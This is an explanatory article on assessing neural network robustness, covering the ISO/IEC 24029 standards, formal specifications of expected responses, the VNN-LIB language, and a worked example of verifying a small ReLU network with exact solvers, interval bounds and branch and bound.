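# Formal verification and statistical assessment of neural network robustness: why proofs need a precise specification of the expected response

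## What robustness is and the two ways of assessing it

Robustness is the ability of a neural network to keep performing acceptably when its inputs or working conditions change. Engineers assess it in two main ways. In formal verification, they try to prove mathematically that the output meets a stated condition for every input in some set. In statistical assessment, they run the network on a sample of inputs and measure how often, or by how much, it goes wrong. Both methods require some idea of what counts as acceptable, but they differ in how much of that idea must be written down before the work starts.

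A neural network is a function. Numbers go in, layers of simple arithmetic units with weighted links between them transform those numbers, and other numbers come out. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Suppose a carmaker trains a network to label photographs of road signs. A small colour photograph, 32 pixels by 32, is a list of 3,072 numbers, each a brightness from 0 to 255. From this list x the network computes a score pᵢ(x) for every kind of sign i, roughly a probability, and its output is the sign with the highest score:

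f(x) = the i for which pᵢ(x) is largest

ISO/IEC (2023), an international standard on formal methods for neural networks, also describes an image classifier as a function, so that a question such as "can a change to one pixel change the label?" becomes a mathematical statement that is true or false for a given network and image.

There are 256³⁰⁷² possible photographs of that size, a number about 7,400 digits long, and nearly all of them look like static. The carmaker cares about a tiny part of this space called the *domain*, which is the set of inputs that the network's makers intend it to handle. The domain is described by bounded attributes. For road signs, these might be the country, the size of the sign in the picture, the time of day and the visibility. For face capture, ISO/IEC suggests, as an example, faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% of the face in view. Attributes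 can also be non-numerical, such as the words in a sentence when the input is text.

A *perturbation* is a change to an input, such as fog, noise from a cheap camera, a slight rotation or, in text, a typing error. Most perturbations are unintentional. Two scans of the same patient, for example, differ because the patient has moved slightly or the light in the room has changed. Others are deliberate, as when an attacker alters an image very slightly to make the classifier fail. Engineers call the result an adversarial example. For either kind, the *expected response* is how the network's output should change, if at all.

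### What it means to keep performing

ISO/IEC (2021), in an overview of the field, gives the official definition of robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". ISO/IEC (2025), in a draft standard on statistical methods, acknowledges that maintaining performance can refer to a broad range of practical expectations. The definition therefore leaves open whether the output must stay the same or may change within a limit.

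The same network can pass or fail on the same two photographs, depending on the response specified, as an invented example shows. In clear air the road-sign network gives a 50 km/h sign a score of 0.98. In fog the score for that sign drops to 0.70, still the highest of all the scores. An engineer who wants the label to stay the same, f(x′) = f(x), where x′ is the foggy photograph, passes the network. A colleague who allows the score to move by at most 0.10 fails it, because the score moved by 0.28. Someone else on the team may want the score to fall as visibility falls, so that the car can slow down or hand over to the driver. By that standard the network passes, and a network that still scored 0.98 in fog too thick for any human to read the sign would be a concern.

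The standards name some of these expectations. *Stability* means that the output should stay the same, *sensitivity* concerns how much the output changes, and *reachability* concerns whether a machine controlled by a network can reach a given set of states. Sensitivity can also cover the direction of a change. ISO/IEC gives the example of software that judges whether a text is favourable. When a tester adds a positive phrase to the end of the text, the software's confidence in "positive" should rise, or at least not fall by more than a set amount.

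An unchanged output is not always correct. A road-sign classifier should give the same label after a rotation of five degrees, but a clockwise quarter turn makes a keep-right sign into a keep-left sign, so the label should change. A network can also be perfectly stable and still be wrong, for example if it labels every photograph "50 km/h". ISO/IEC therefore treats robustness as the ability to maintain an established level of performance, where performance is the measured quality of the outputs in typical conditions.

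The same ISO/IEC draft also allows for robustness through organisational measures, such as detecting the fog and passing control to an operator, so the network does not have to cope with the perturbation by itself. In that case, the assessor tests the detection, and the expected response is an alarm instead of a correct label.

### Inside the domain and outside it

How much robustness it is fair to expect also depends on whether the perturbed input still belongs to the domain. *In-domain robustness* concerns unusual conditions within the intended use, while *out-of-domain robustness*, which the standards usually call "out-of-distribution" (OOD), concerns conditions beyond it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, ISO/IEC counts a poor microphone, background talk and rare technical words borrowed from English as in-domain, and Austrian German as out-of-domain. Testing the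 system on Austrian speakers shows users what to expect if they try it on Austrian German, but does not imply that its makers designed it for that.

In the road sign example, whether a wrong label in fog counts as a defect depends on how the carmaker defined the domain. If the description says "visibility down to 100 metres", moderate fog is inside the domain and a wrong label is a defect. If it says "clear daylight", the same fog is outside the domain, and one might at most expect the system to flag the picture as unfamiliar.

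The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. ISO/IEC also counts a changed mixture of familiar inputs as an OOD concern. A recogniser intended for equal numbers of male and female speakers may score differently overall when 80% of the speakers are men, even though every voice is of a kind it was built for. Yet the draft discusses robustness to data shifts under the heading "In-domain robustness assessment". An assessor would do better to describe the shift than to rely on either label.

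### Every input, or a share of them

Suppose the carmaker has chosen an expected response and written it as a condition that a computer can check over a stated set of inputs S. This statement is a *response specification*. The carmaker can then make two different claims. The universal claim is that the output meets the condition for every input x in S. The claim about a proportion is that if x is drawn at random from a stated distribution D, the probability that the output breaks the condition is at most some small number p.

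ISO/IEC gives "how many defective units are produced?" as a question suited to statistical methods, and "does the system always operate within the specified safety bounds?" as one suited to formal methods. Sampling, however extensive, cannot show that a system always stays within its bounds. If the road-sign network labels 10,000 foggy photographs without a mistake, its error rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the photographs are independent draws from the kind of fog that the cars will meet. Even then, a fleet that photographs a million signs in fog could mislabel 300 of them without contradicting the test.

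A single photograph that breaks the condition refutes the universal claim, whether it was found by mathematical search or by chance. Engineers call such an input a counterexample.

A formal method is *sound* if whatever it declares proven is true of the model it analysed. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Many methods are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes stop without an answer. This is why ISO/IEC lists an inconclusive result as a possible outcome alongside proof and counterexample. Sampling is not sound in this sense, because a run without failures proves nothing about untested inputs. ISO/IEC also describes the statistical methods that estimate failure probabilities as not sound. A sampler can select any input, but it tests only a vanishingly small part of a set with 256³⁰⁷² members, so ISO/IEC is generous in adding that these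 methods "can explore the entire input space".

A proof covers every input in the set S, but S is often small. *Local robustness* is a response specification for the neighbourhood of one reference input, such as all rotations of one photograph of a car by up to five degrees. ISO/IEC warns that such a guarantee does not extend to the other photographs in the test set. *Global robustness* covers every input in the domain. It is a much stronger claim and harder to specify, especially when the individual numbers in the input have no meaning of their own, as with pixels.

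Engineers may change the numerical precision of a network to fit the chip in the car, and ISO/IEC notes that this can affect its robustness. A proof covers only the model that was analysed, so it does not automatically apply to the changed version.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The documents cited so far belong to one series, ISO/IEC 24029, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, from the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence. Part 1 (March 2021) is a technical report that gives an overview and sets no requirements. Part 2 (August 2023) is an international standard on formal methods. Part 3 covers statistical methods.

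Part 1 sorts the methods into three groups, which are statistical, formal and "empirical", the last including field trials and expert judgement. ISO/IEC explains that one can characterise a system through either observation or proof, and that it split observation into statistical and empirical methods because results that include subjective judgement are not always reproducible. The division between observation and proof is the one that matters for specifications.

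The ISO/IEC text of Part 3 dated 8 December 2025 is a draft. The British standards body, BSI, issued an identical draft, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), on 2 February 2026. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue shows the ISO/IEC draft at stage 40.60, the close of voting, on 28 April. The August issue of ISO's bulletin, *ISO Update* (ISO, 2026), does not list Part 3 among the information-technology final drafts that ISO sent to its members for a vote in July. None of these records shows a published edition, so a later text may differ from the December 2025 draft, including in the passage most relevant here.

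That passage is a note in the subclause "General" of the clause "Robustness properties measurable using statistical methods". Just before it, ISO/IEC suggests that specifying in advance exactly which responses to a perturbation count as robust can be useful, depending on the approach and on how precise the assessment has to be. In the note, ISO/IEC says that formal methods require this detailed specification and refers the reader to Part 2 for details. Only some statistical methods require it, because "those expectations can also be captured implicitly through the data used".

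Formal methods need a mathematically defined requirement, because without one there is no statement to prove. In Part 2, ISO/IEC describes the classical approach as three steps: define the system in a mathematical model, define the requirement mathematically, and apply a method that assesses whether the model meets the requirement.

Data can also express an expectation about how a network should respond. For example, someone who tests a network on foggy photographs, each labelled with the sign that a person recognised in it, expects the network to give the right sign in fog, even though nobody has defined fog or stated a rule about scores. Depending on the method, the data may be an ordinary test set, pairs of matching items or two contrasting sets.

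The note does not exempt statistical assessment from specifications altogether. In the same subclause, the ISO/IEC draft requires an organisation to document the intended domain and to say whether it is assessing in-domain or OOD robustness. It requires a more detailed specification of the expected behaviour only "if applicable and needed" for the chosen method. Under ISO's drafting rules, a note can inform but cannot impose requirements, so this conditional clause is the binding part, and it would keep most of the note's practical effect if the note were removed.

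An assessment that measures how far performance drops in fog also needs a pass mark. ISO/IEC requires the assessor to set this threshold beforehand, taking into account the task and the context of use. The data can supply the right answer for each photograph, but a person still has to decide how many wrong answers are tolerable and write that down.

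## What a formal specification of the expected response contains

A formal method needs more in writing than a pass mark. It relies on a verifier, a program that tries to prove a response specification for a network or to find an input that breaks it. Most verifiers accept a specification in the form that Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe:

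for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. The arrow means "implies", so the line means that whenever an input meets P, the network's output for that input meets Q. The set S from the previous section consists of the inputs that meet P, and a counterexample is a member of S whose output breaks Q. Q often concerns the scores, so from here on f(x) stands for the full list of scores pᵢ(x), and label(x) for the class with the highest score.

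A property that must hold "for every x" must also hold for inputs that nobody has collected. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this is why a network cannot learn such a property from data alone.

### Choosing the two conditions

The domain and the perturbation define P. ISO/IEC recommends that a robustness specification bound the attributes it uses. "Moderate fog" has no bounds, so it does not define a set of inputs for a verifier to search. The proof covers few of the situations the car will meet if P is too narrow. If P is too wide, it includes inputs for which Q is the wrong requirement, such as the keep-right sign after a quarter turn, and the verifier returns counterexamples that do not show a fault in the network.

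P can also be empty by accident. Suppose an engineer swaps two bounds, so that a pixel must be at least 0.8 and at most 0.2. No input satisfies P, so there can be no counterexample, and the claim is true of every network, including untrained ones.

The engineer derives Q from how the rest of the system uses the output. If Q is vague, colleagues can reach opposite verdicts on the same network, as in the fog example. If Q is too weak, useless networks will satisfy it.

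### The four properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2

In Part 2, ISO/IEC describes stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability in words. Researchers have formulas for the first two. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, define local robustness as stability around a reference input x:

for every x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

The double bars measure the distance between two inputs, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance allowed. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single number in the list. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 then lets all the pixels change at once, each by up to 0.01. ISO/IEC also accepts the open question of how large the stable region is, in place of a yes-or-no claim. It recommends stability for classification and other decisions, but not for chaotic systems, where a tiny change in the input can correctly lead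 to a very different result.

For sensitivity, the formula limits how far the output may move. Cordeiro and colleagues give this version, which they call simply robustness:

for every x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

In the foggy sign example, the engineer set δ (delta), the most the score may fall, to 0.10. ISO/IEC considers sensitivity especially suitable for networks that estimate a quantity, because it often allows a direct proof against the true values.

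Both formulas are called robustness, but neither implies the other. A network might score a sign 0.51 for "50 km/h" and 0.49 for "80 km/h". If a little noise lowers the first score by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, the label flips. This violates stability, even though each score changes by much less than the allowed δ = 0.10.

The word "sensitivity" also needs care, because Parts 2 and 3 use it differently. In Part 2, it is the extent to which the output varies. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describes it as the ability to produce outputs within a certain neighbourhood, or as the variation of the model's confidence. Under the neighbourhood description, a more sensitive network's output varies less, which is the opposite of the meaning in Part 2.

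In the published edition of Part 2, a note describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts the definition just above it. The note is probably an editing slip, because in the 2022 draft ISO/IEC said the opposite, that sensitivity means responding to informative changes. An assessor who writes down ε and δ does not depend on any of these wordings.

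Relevance concerns whether the network's output depends on appropriate inputs. The assessor ranks the inputs by their influence on the output and compares the result with the developer's desired ranking. ISO/IEC gives the example of checking whether the most influential pixels in a picture of a vehicle lie on a specific part, such as the wheels. Specifying this formally as "for every x in S, the pixel with the greatest influence is a wheel pixel" would require choosing one of several ways to calculate influence and defining "wheel pixel" for every image in S, including images that nobody has seen. It is also debatable whether wheels should have the most influence, since a windscreen is good evidence of a car too.

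ISO/IEC expects such debates. It notes that two networks with very different rankings can both be acceptable, and suggests a vote as one way to settle disagreements. If nobody can define the expected ranking in advance, it asks for at least a method of evaluating the results, which amounts to having a P without a Q. A formal method can still help calculate the influences, but a person judges the results.

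Reachability concerns a machine that acts repeatedly, such as an aircraft under the control of a network. The specification therefore needs a model E of the environment, which gives the next state s from the current state and the network's output:

sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, f(sₜ))

For a set I of starting states and a set B of states to avoid, such as collisions, one can write the requirement as

for every s₀ in I and every step t up to T: sₜ is not in B

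If the environment is partly random, the requirement becomes a limit on the probability of reaching B. Engineers can also leave I unspecified and use a formal method to find the starting states from which the machine stays safe. According to ISO/IEC, the advantage of reachability is that it covers high-level safety properties that go beyond single inputs and outputs. However, the results depend on E. If real aircraft climb more slowly than the aircraft in E, a proof that they never collide may not hold in real flight.

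### Translating "a car rotated by up to 5 degrees is still a car"

This requirement is the example of a local property in Part 2, which states it only in words. The wording is ambiguous because it could refer to a rotation of the picture or of the car. ISO/IEC means a rotation of the picture, as if someone had tilted the camera. If the car itself turned by five degrees on the road, parts of its side that are not in the original photograph would become visible.

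The engineer starts with a reference image x₀ that a person has labelled "car" and has to decide whether the expected answer comes from that label or from the network. If Q is label(x) = label(x₀), as in the formula of Alberti and colleagues, the expected answer is whatever the network outputs for x₀. A network that mistakes the car for a lorry passes if it repeats the mistake at every angle. If Q is label(x) = car, the same network fails because x₀ itself is a counterexample. The two versions agree when the network classifies x₀ correctly, which is the case ISO/IEC describes.

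Next comes the set of rotated images. Let rot(x₀, θ) be the photograph turned by θ degrees. Then P is

P(x): x = rot(x₀, θ) for some θ between −5 and 5

To define rot, the engineer has to choose the centre of rotation, the colour that fills the empty corners, and a rule for calculating a new pixel that overlaps several old ones. The range includes angles such as 3.217 degrees, so checking the eleven whole-number angles is not enough.

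Most verifiers expect linear conditions, such as an upper and a lower limit for each pixel, and this P is not one. As θ changes, the image follows a curve through the space of 3,072 numbers. The engineer can place the rotation in front of the network as an extra stage of calculation, so that the angle becomes the only input and P is simply −5 ≤ θ ≤ 5. The verifier then has to handle the arithmetic of rotation as well. Alternatively, the engineer can enclose the curve in a box. For each number xᵢ in the image, let lᵢ be a value that it never falls below at any of these angles and uᵢ a value that it never exceeds:

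P(x): lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i

Every rotated image lies in the box, so a proof for the box also holds for the rotations. However, the box also contains many other images. In a 32-by-32-pixel picture, a five-degree turn moves the corners by nearly two pixels, so a pixel near the edge may go from dark to bright. Each pixel in the box can take any value in its range regardless of its neighbours, so most images in the box look like a speckled car rather than a rotated one. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineer still has to check whether it is a rotation.

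The output condition is a set of inequalities on the scores:

Q: p_car(x) > pⱼ(x) for every other class j

With ten classes, the specification contains nine inequalities, each comparing the right class's score with that of another class. The choice between ">" and "≥" determines whether a tie is a failure. Cordeiro and colleagues give a sample specification that requires the right class to have a strictly higher score, while one by Alberti and colleagues accepts a tie.

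Finally, the engineer negates the claim, because the verifier searches for a violation:

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i, and pⱼ(x) ≥ p_car(x) for at least one class j other than car

If no such x exists, the requirement holds for the whole box. Negating Q turns the "and" that joined the nine inequalities into an "or", and ">" into "≥". In VNN-LIB, the usual language for such queries, the engineer has to negate Q by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. Someone who forgets and submits P together with Q is asking for an image that the network classifies correctly. The verifier can then return x₀ itself, which looks like a counterexample even though the network classifies it correctly.

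### Local and global specifications

The specification for the rotated car is local because it takes its reference answer from one labelled photograph. Such specifications are easy to write. A short program can produce 10,000 of them from 10,000 labelled photographs, and nobody has to define what a car looks like. For images and text, Alberti and colleagues consider it often impractical, if not impossible, to specify the task itself, and they say this is why research has concentrated on local robustness. A later section covers how far labelled examples can stand in for a definition.

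A global specification has no single example to borrow from. One solution is to compare any two similar inputs with each other. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use this definition for one of the network's outputs, fₖ:

for every y and z in Ω: ‖y − z‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |fₖ(y) − fₖ(z)| ≤ δ

Ω (omega) is a box that contains the permitted range of every input. A local specification fixes the reference input and lets only the perturbed input vary. Here both vary, so the verifier has to reason about two runs of the network at once. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar readings of the surroundings should not lead to drastically different control actions. One can require this without knowing the right action for any reading.

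The same approach fails for labels. If a classifier uses at least two labels within Ω, there is a boundary between them, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. Only a network that gives every input in Ω the same label could pass. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a more lenient version, confidence-based robustness, which exempts inputs close to such a boundary.

The other solution is to state the right answer directly, which is possible when the inputs have a meaning of their own. The standard example, and the oldest benchmark in the field, is the network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of the user's own aircraft and an intruder. Its five possible outputs are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The engineers who designed the software also wrote the properties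 for the benchmark. Cordeiro and colleagues summarise Property 3 as follows: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In the P and Q form, this becomes

P(x): aₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ bₖ for each of the five measurements

Q: at least one other advisory ranks above "clear of conflict"

This specification contains no labelled example. It can define "directly ahead" as a range of angles, whereas no range of brightness for a single pixel defines "car". Someone still has to decide how many degrees off the nose count as directly ahead, and if the range is too narrow, the proof will not cover some dangerous encounters. Q is also weak, since a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it, so engineers need several properties to describe acceptable advice. Keeping the two aircraft apart over a whole series of turns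 is a reachability property, which Property 3 does not establish because it concerns one piece of advice at a time.

### VNN-LIB

Engineers submit these conditions to a verifier in a common language called VNN-LIB, which the annual verifier competition, VNN-COMP, uses. A VNN-LIB file contains only the conditions on inputs and outputs. The network is in a separate file in the ONNX format.

A formula such as ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε is short because x stands for all the pixels at once. VNN-LIB 1.0 has no such shorthand, so each pixel is a separate variable (X0, X1, X2 and so on) with its own lower and upper bounds. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness specification for images of just under 800 pixels that runs to a couple of thousand lines. With one declaration and two bounds per input value, each road-sign photograph would need more than 9,200 lines of its own. Hardly anyone will proofread such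 a file, so a mistake in the script that generates it can easily go unnoticed.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies further problems with version 1.0 of the language. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so the makers of different verifiers implemented incompatible variants. It also had no formal semantics, which is a rule that determines which mathematical problem a file represents. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier solves the right problem. Version 1.0 also assumed one network with one input and one output, so engineers who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into a single ONNX file, which differed from the files in use.

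Version 1.0 also offered no way to choose the type of number. Many verifiers calculate as if numbers were exact, but computers round their results. This difference can invalidate a proof, and Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who searched for and found inputs that violate the proven property when the computer rounds.

Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, a type system and a semantics. A query first declares each network, with the number type and dimensions of its inputs and outputs, and then lists the conditions. For example, `(assert (<= X[0,2] 1.0))` means that the number in row 0, column 2 of the input X is at most 1. To have the verifier ignore rounding, the user has to choose the type "real", which signals that the result may not hold for the network as it runs. A query can now cover several networks, or the same network twice, as the global specification of Fukuda and colleagues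 requires. It can also compare a network with a retrained or lower-precision copy, and put conditions on values inside the network.

The new version of VNN-LIB still requires every condition on a pixel to name that pixel individually, so the files remain long. A query is still a check for whether some input satisfies all the conditions, so users must still negate the property they want to prove. The semantics also depends on a precise definition of what an ONNX file means, which does not yet exist. Roy and colleagues therefore list what such a definition must supply and define VNN-LIB relative to that list. They report that a working group formed in 2024 to define part of ONNX had still not announced a release date in 2026.

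### CAISAR and Vehicle

Two higher-level languages let engineers write something closer to the original formula and have a compiler generate the long files. One is CAISAR, from CEA, the French atomic energy commission. In a few lines, an engineer can name a file of labelled images, set ε to 0.01 and require the right label for every input within ε of each image. Alberti and colleagues also show a specification that requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 for any five inputs between 0 and 1. Existing verifiers could not handle this directly, so CAISAR rewrites the two networks and part of the specification as one larger network. It can pass the resulting queries to nine verification tools.

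Vehicle is a functional programming language in which authors build specifications from reusable definitions. For example, they can define "valid image" and "within ε" once and then combine them. Vehicle also checks the dimensions of images and outputs, so it rejects a specification for images of the wrong size before verification starts. Its compiler can turn a specification into a training objective. It can also pass a proven property to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs, where engineers can use the property in a proof about a larger system. Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both languages.

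Both languages make it easier to see what a specification contains. The engineer still has to choose ε.

### From the world to pixel values

A carmaker's requirement is about signs, cars and weather, while a verifier works with lists of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the *embedding gap*. To bridge it, they divide a proof about a whole system into three claims. The first is that the network has some property of its numerical inputs and outputs. The second is that any network with that property, together with the steps that convert real things into numbers and back, gives acceptable answers about those things. The third is that any system that receives such answers meets the requirement. The verifiers described here establish only the first claim.

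Converting the data can change what a specification means. Programs commonly rescale an image before passing it to a network, and Alberti and colleagues point out that this step is usually in neither the network file nor the VNN-LIB file. Suppose a program divides each brightness by 255, subtracts an average and divides the result by 0.25. A change of one brightness level, the smallest a camera can record, then moves the network's input by about 0.016. If an engineer proves stability for ε = 0.01 on these rescaled numbers, the proof covers no real photograph except the reference photograph.

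An engineer may code a categorical input, such as "no" or "yes", as 0 or 1. A condition with "or" in it makes verification much slower, so the usual shortcut is to allow every value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither "no" nor "yes".

For weather, the difficulty is to find any formula at all. ISO/IEC recommends "relevant proxy specifications" for changes in the environment. A simple proxy for fog would mix each pixel with a grey value g:

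x′ᵢ = (1 − t)·xᵢ + t·g, for t between 0 and 0.5

This is easy to verify because x′ changes linearly with t. But the formula fades the whole picture equally, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A proof covers evenly faded photographs, so someone has to compare them with photographs taken in fog to judge whether they are similar enough.

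## How a verifier uses the specification, and why it cannot give a verdict without one

Once the engineer has expressed P and Q in numbers, the verifier combines them with the network into a single search problem. It looks for an input x that satisfies three conditions at once:

- x meets P.
- Every value inside the network follows from the values before it, according to the weights.
- The output breaks Q.

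The verifier proves that the network meets the specification by showing that no such x exists. If it finds one, that x is a counterexample. If time runs out, or the method is too coarse to decide, the result is inconclusive. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition treats every specification as the definition of a counterexample. Tools therefore report "unsat" (unsatisfiable) for a proof and "sat" for a counterexample, which is easy to misread as the reverse.

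Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, so its users have to trust the verifier or check the proof's steps themselves.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

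h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The network assigns class A if y is positive and class B otherwise. For the reference input (0.5, 0.4), h₁ is 0.9, h₂ is 0.1 and y is 0.7, so the class is A. Suppose the expected response is that the class stays A when each input moves by at most ε:

P: 0.5 − ε ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5 + ε and 0.4 − ε ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.4 + ε

Q: y > 0

The verifier looks for a point that meets P and has y ≤ 0.

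### Exact solvers

With ε = 0.15, x₁ lies between 0.35 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.25 and 0.55. Without the ReLUs, y would be a weighted sum of the inputs and its minimum would be at a corner of this square. But each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so y can follow different formulas in different parts of the square. Since x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.6, the first ReLU always passes its input on. The second can do either, which leaves two cases.

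If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and y simplifies to 3x₂ − x₁. This is positive because 3x₂ is at least 0.75 and x₁ is at most 0.65.

If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6.

Neither case allows y ≤ 0, so the class stays A everywhere in the square. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver automates this kind of argument. It combines logical choices, such as which side of zero each ReLU's input falls on, with the arithmetic that follows from each choice.

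Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice as a switch, a, that must be either 0 or 1. For the second ReLU at ε = 0.15, the conditions are

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, h₂ ≤ 0.4a, h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 0.2(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h₂ to equal x₁ − x₂, and a = 0 forces it to zero. The solver then minimises y over all permitted values and finds a minimum of 0.1 at the corner (0.65, 0.25).

For the values of ε used here, the exact minimum is 0.7 − 4ε. At ε = 0.2, the minimum is −0.1, and it occurs at the point (0.7, 0.2), where h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 0.5. This point is a counterexample, so the network is not stable for ε = 0.2.

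Exact solving becomes slow as networks grow. Thirty ReLUs that can each be active or inactive produce about a billion combinations, although a good solver rules out many of them early. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular networks and properties, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The VNN-COMP benchmark SAT ReLU illustrates this by encoding 100 logic puzzles as small networks, so that a verifier that settles a network also solves the puzzle.

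### Bounds in place of cases

A faster approach is to calculate limits for each value in the network, layer by layer, without considering the cases separately. The simplest limits are intervals. At ε = 0.15, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4. The lowest y compatible with these intervals is 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2.

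The true minimum is 0.1, so the bound is valid but loose. h₁ falls to 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.35, and h₂ falls to 0.4 only when x₁ is 0.65. Interval arithmetic allows both at once because it does not track that the two units share an input. In general, the intervals give y ≥ 0.7 − 6ε.

| ε | Interval bound on y | Result from intervals | Exact minimum of y | Result from exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
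| 0.10 | 0.1 | proof | 0.3 | proof |
| 0.15 | −0.2 | inconclusive | 0.1 | proof |
| 0.20 | −0.5 | inconclusive | −0.1 | counterexample |

Intervals give the same inconclusive result at 0.15, where the network is stable, as at 0.20, where it is not.

Such calculations are based on abstract interpretation, a general theory that dates from the late 1970s. Urban and Miné's *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes its central idea as over-approximation, in which the analyser replaces the exact set of possible behaviours with a larger set that is easier to calculate. The method is sound because any property that holds for every behaviour in the larger set also holds for every behaviour in the exact one. It is incomplete because the larger set can contain violations that the program never produces, which Urban and Miné call false alarms.

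Better shapes give fewer false alarms. CORA and PyRAT, two of the tools in VNN-COMP, use zonotopes, which can record that two values depend on the same input. Another family, which includes DeepPoly and CROWN, traps each ReLU between straight lines. In the example, the input of the second ReLU runs from −0.2 to 0.4, and over that range h₂ never rises above the line (2/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2). Substituting this line for h₂ gives

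y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (4/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)

The lowest value of the right-hand side in the square is 0.1, so this method proves stability at ε = 0.15 without checking separate cases. The bound is exact only because the line meets the ReLU at the corner where y is lowest. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs usually add up from layer to layer.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. This is *branch and bound*. Even plain intervals are then enough for the example at ε = 0.15:

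| Range of x₁ | Interval bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.65 | −0.2 | split at 0.5 |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | 0.1 | proven |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | −0.05 | split at 0.575 |
| 0.5 to 0.575 | 0.1 | proven |
| 0.575 to 0.65 | 0.025 | proven |

The three proven ranges cover the whole square, so the class stays A throughout. This way of splitting suits networks with few inputs, because with 3,072 pixels, halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

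For images, verifiers usually split on the ReLUs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard algorithm. A fast approximate verifier first calculates p̂, a lower bound on the margin by which the network meets the specification. If p̂ is positive, that part of the problem is proven. If not, the algorithm picks a ReLU and creates two subproblems, one in which the ReLU's input is negative and one in which it is not. The ReLU is linear in each subproblem, so the bounds usually become tighter.

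In the worked network, splitting on the second ReLU produces the same two cases as the exact solver. Branch and bound therefore uses exact case analysis, but only where the bounds fail to give a verdict. Once every ReLU has a fixed side, no approximation remains, so the method is complete in principle.

The order in which a verifier searches subproblems also affects its speed. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that starts with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by p̂ and by how often it has already split them. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 80 times over existing approaches on 690 problems with small images. The gains were greatest where a counterexample existed, since a proof has to cover every subproblem regardless of order.

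### Changing only the expected response

Now keep the network, the reference input and ε = 0.15, and replace Q with a limit on sensitivity:

Q: |y − 0.7| ≤ 0.5

At (0.65, 0.25), y has fallen by 0.6 to 0.1, so this point is a counterexample to "y moves by at most 0.5". The network still satisfies "the class stays A" on the same inputs.

Conversely, a network can meet the sensitivity limit and still change the class, as happened with the scores of 0.51 and 0.49. With ε = 0.2 and a limit of 1, y falls by at most 0.8 and rises by at most 0.5, so the network meets the limit, but (0.7, 0.2) still changes the class.

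A verdict such as "verified" applies to the network and the specification together. In VNN-COMP, verifiers work on instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. A certificate that named only the network would leave out most of what the verifier had established.

### Can a verifier do without Q?

Formal methods require a detailed specification, according to ISO/IEC's note. The algorithms support this, because they use Q throughout the search, not only when they report a result. In the branch-and-bound algorithm of Ren and colleagues, p̂ is the minimum of a function derived from Q. Without Q, the algorithm has nothing to bound and no rule for when to split or stop. In an exact solver, every input in P would satisfy a query that left out the negated Q, so the answer "sat" would mean nothing.

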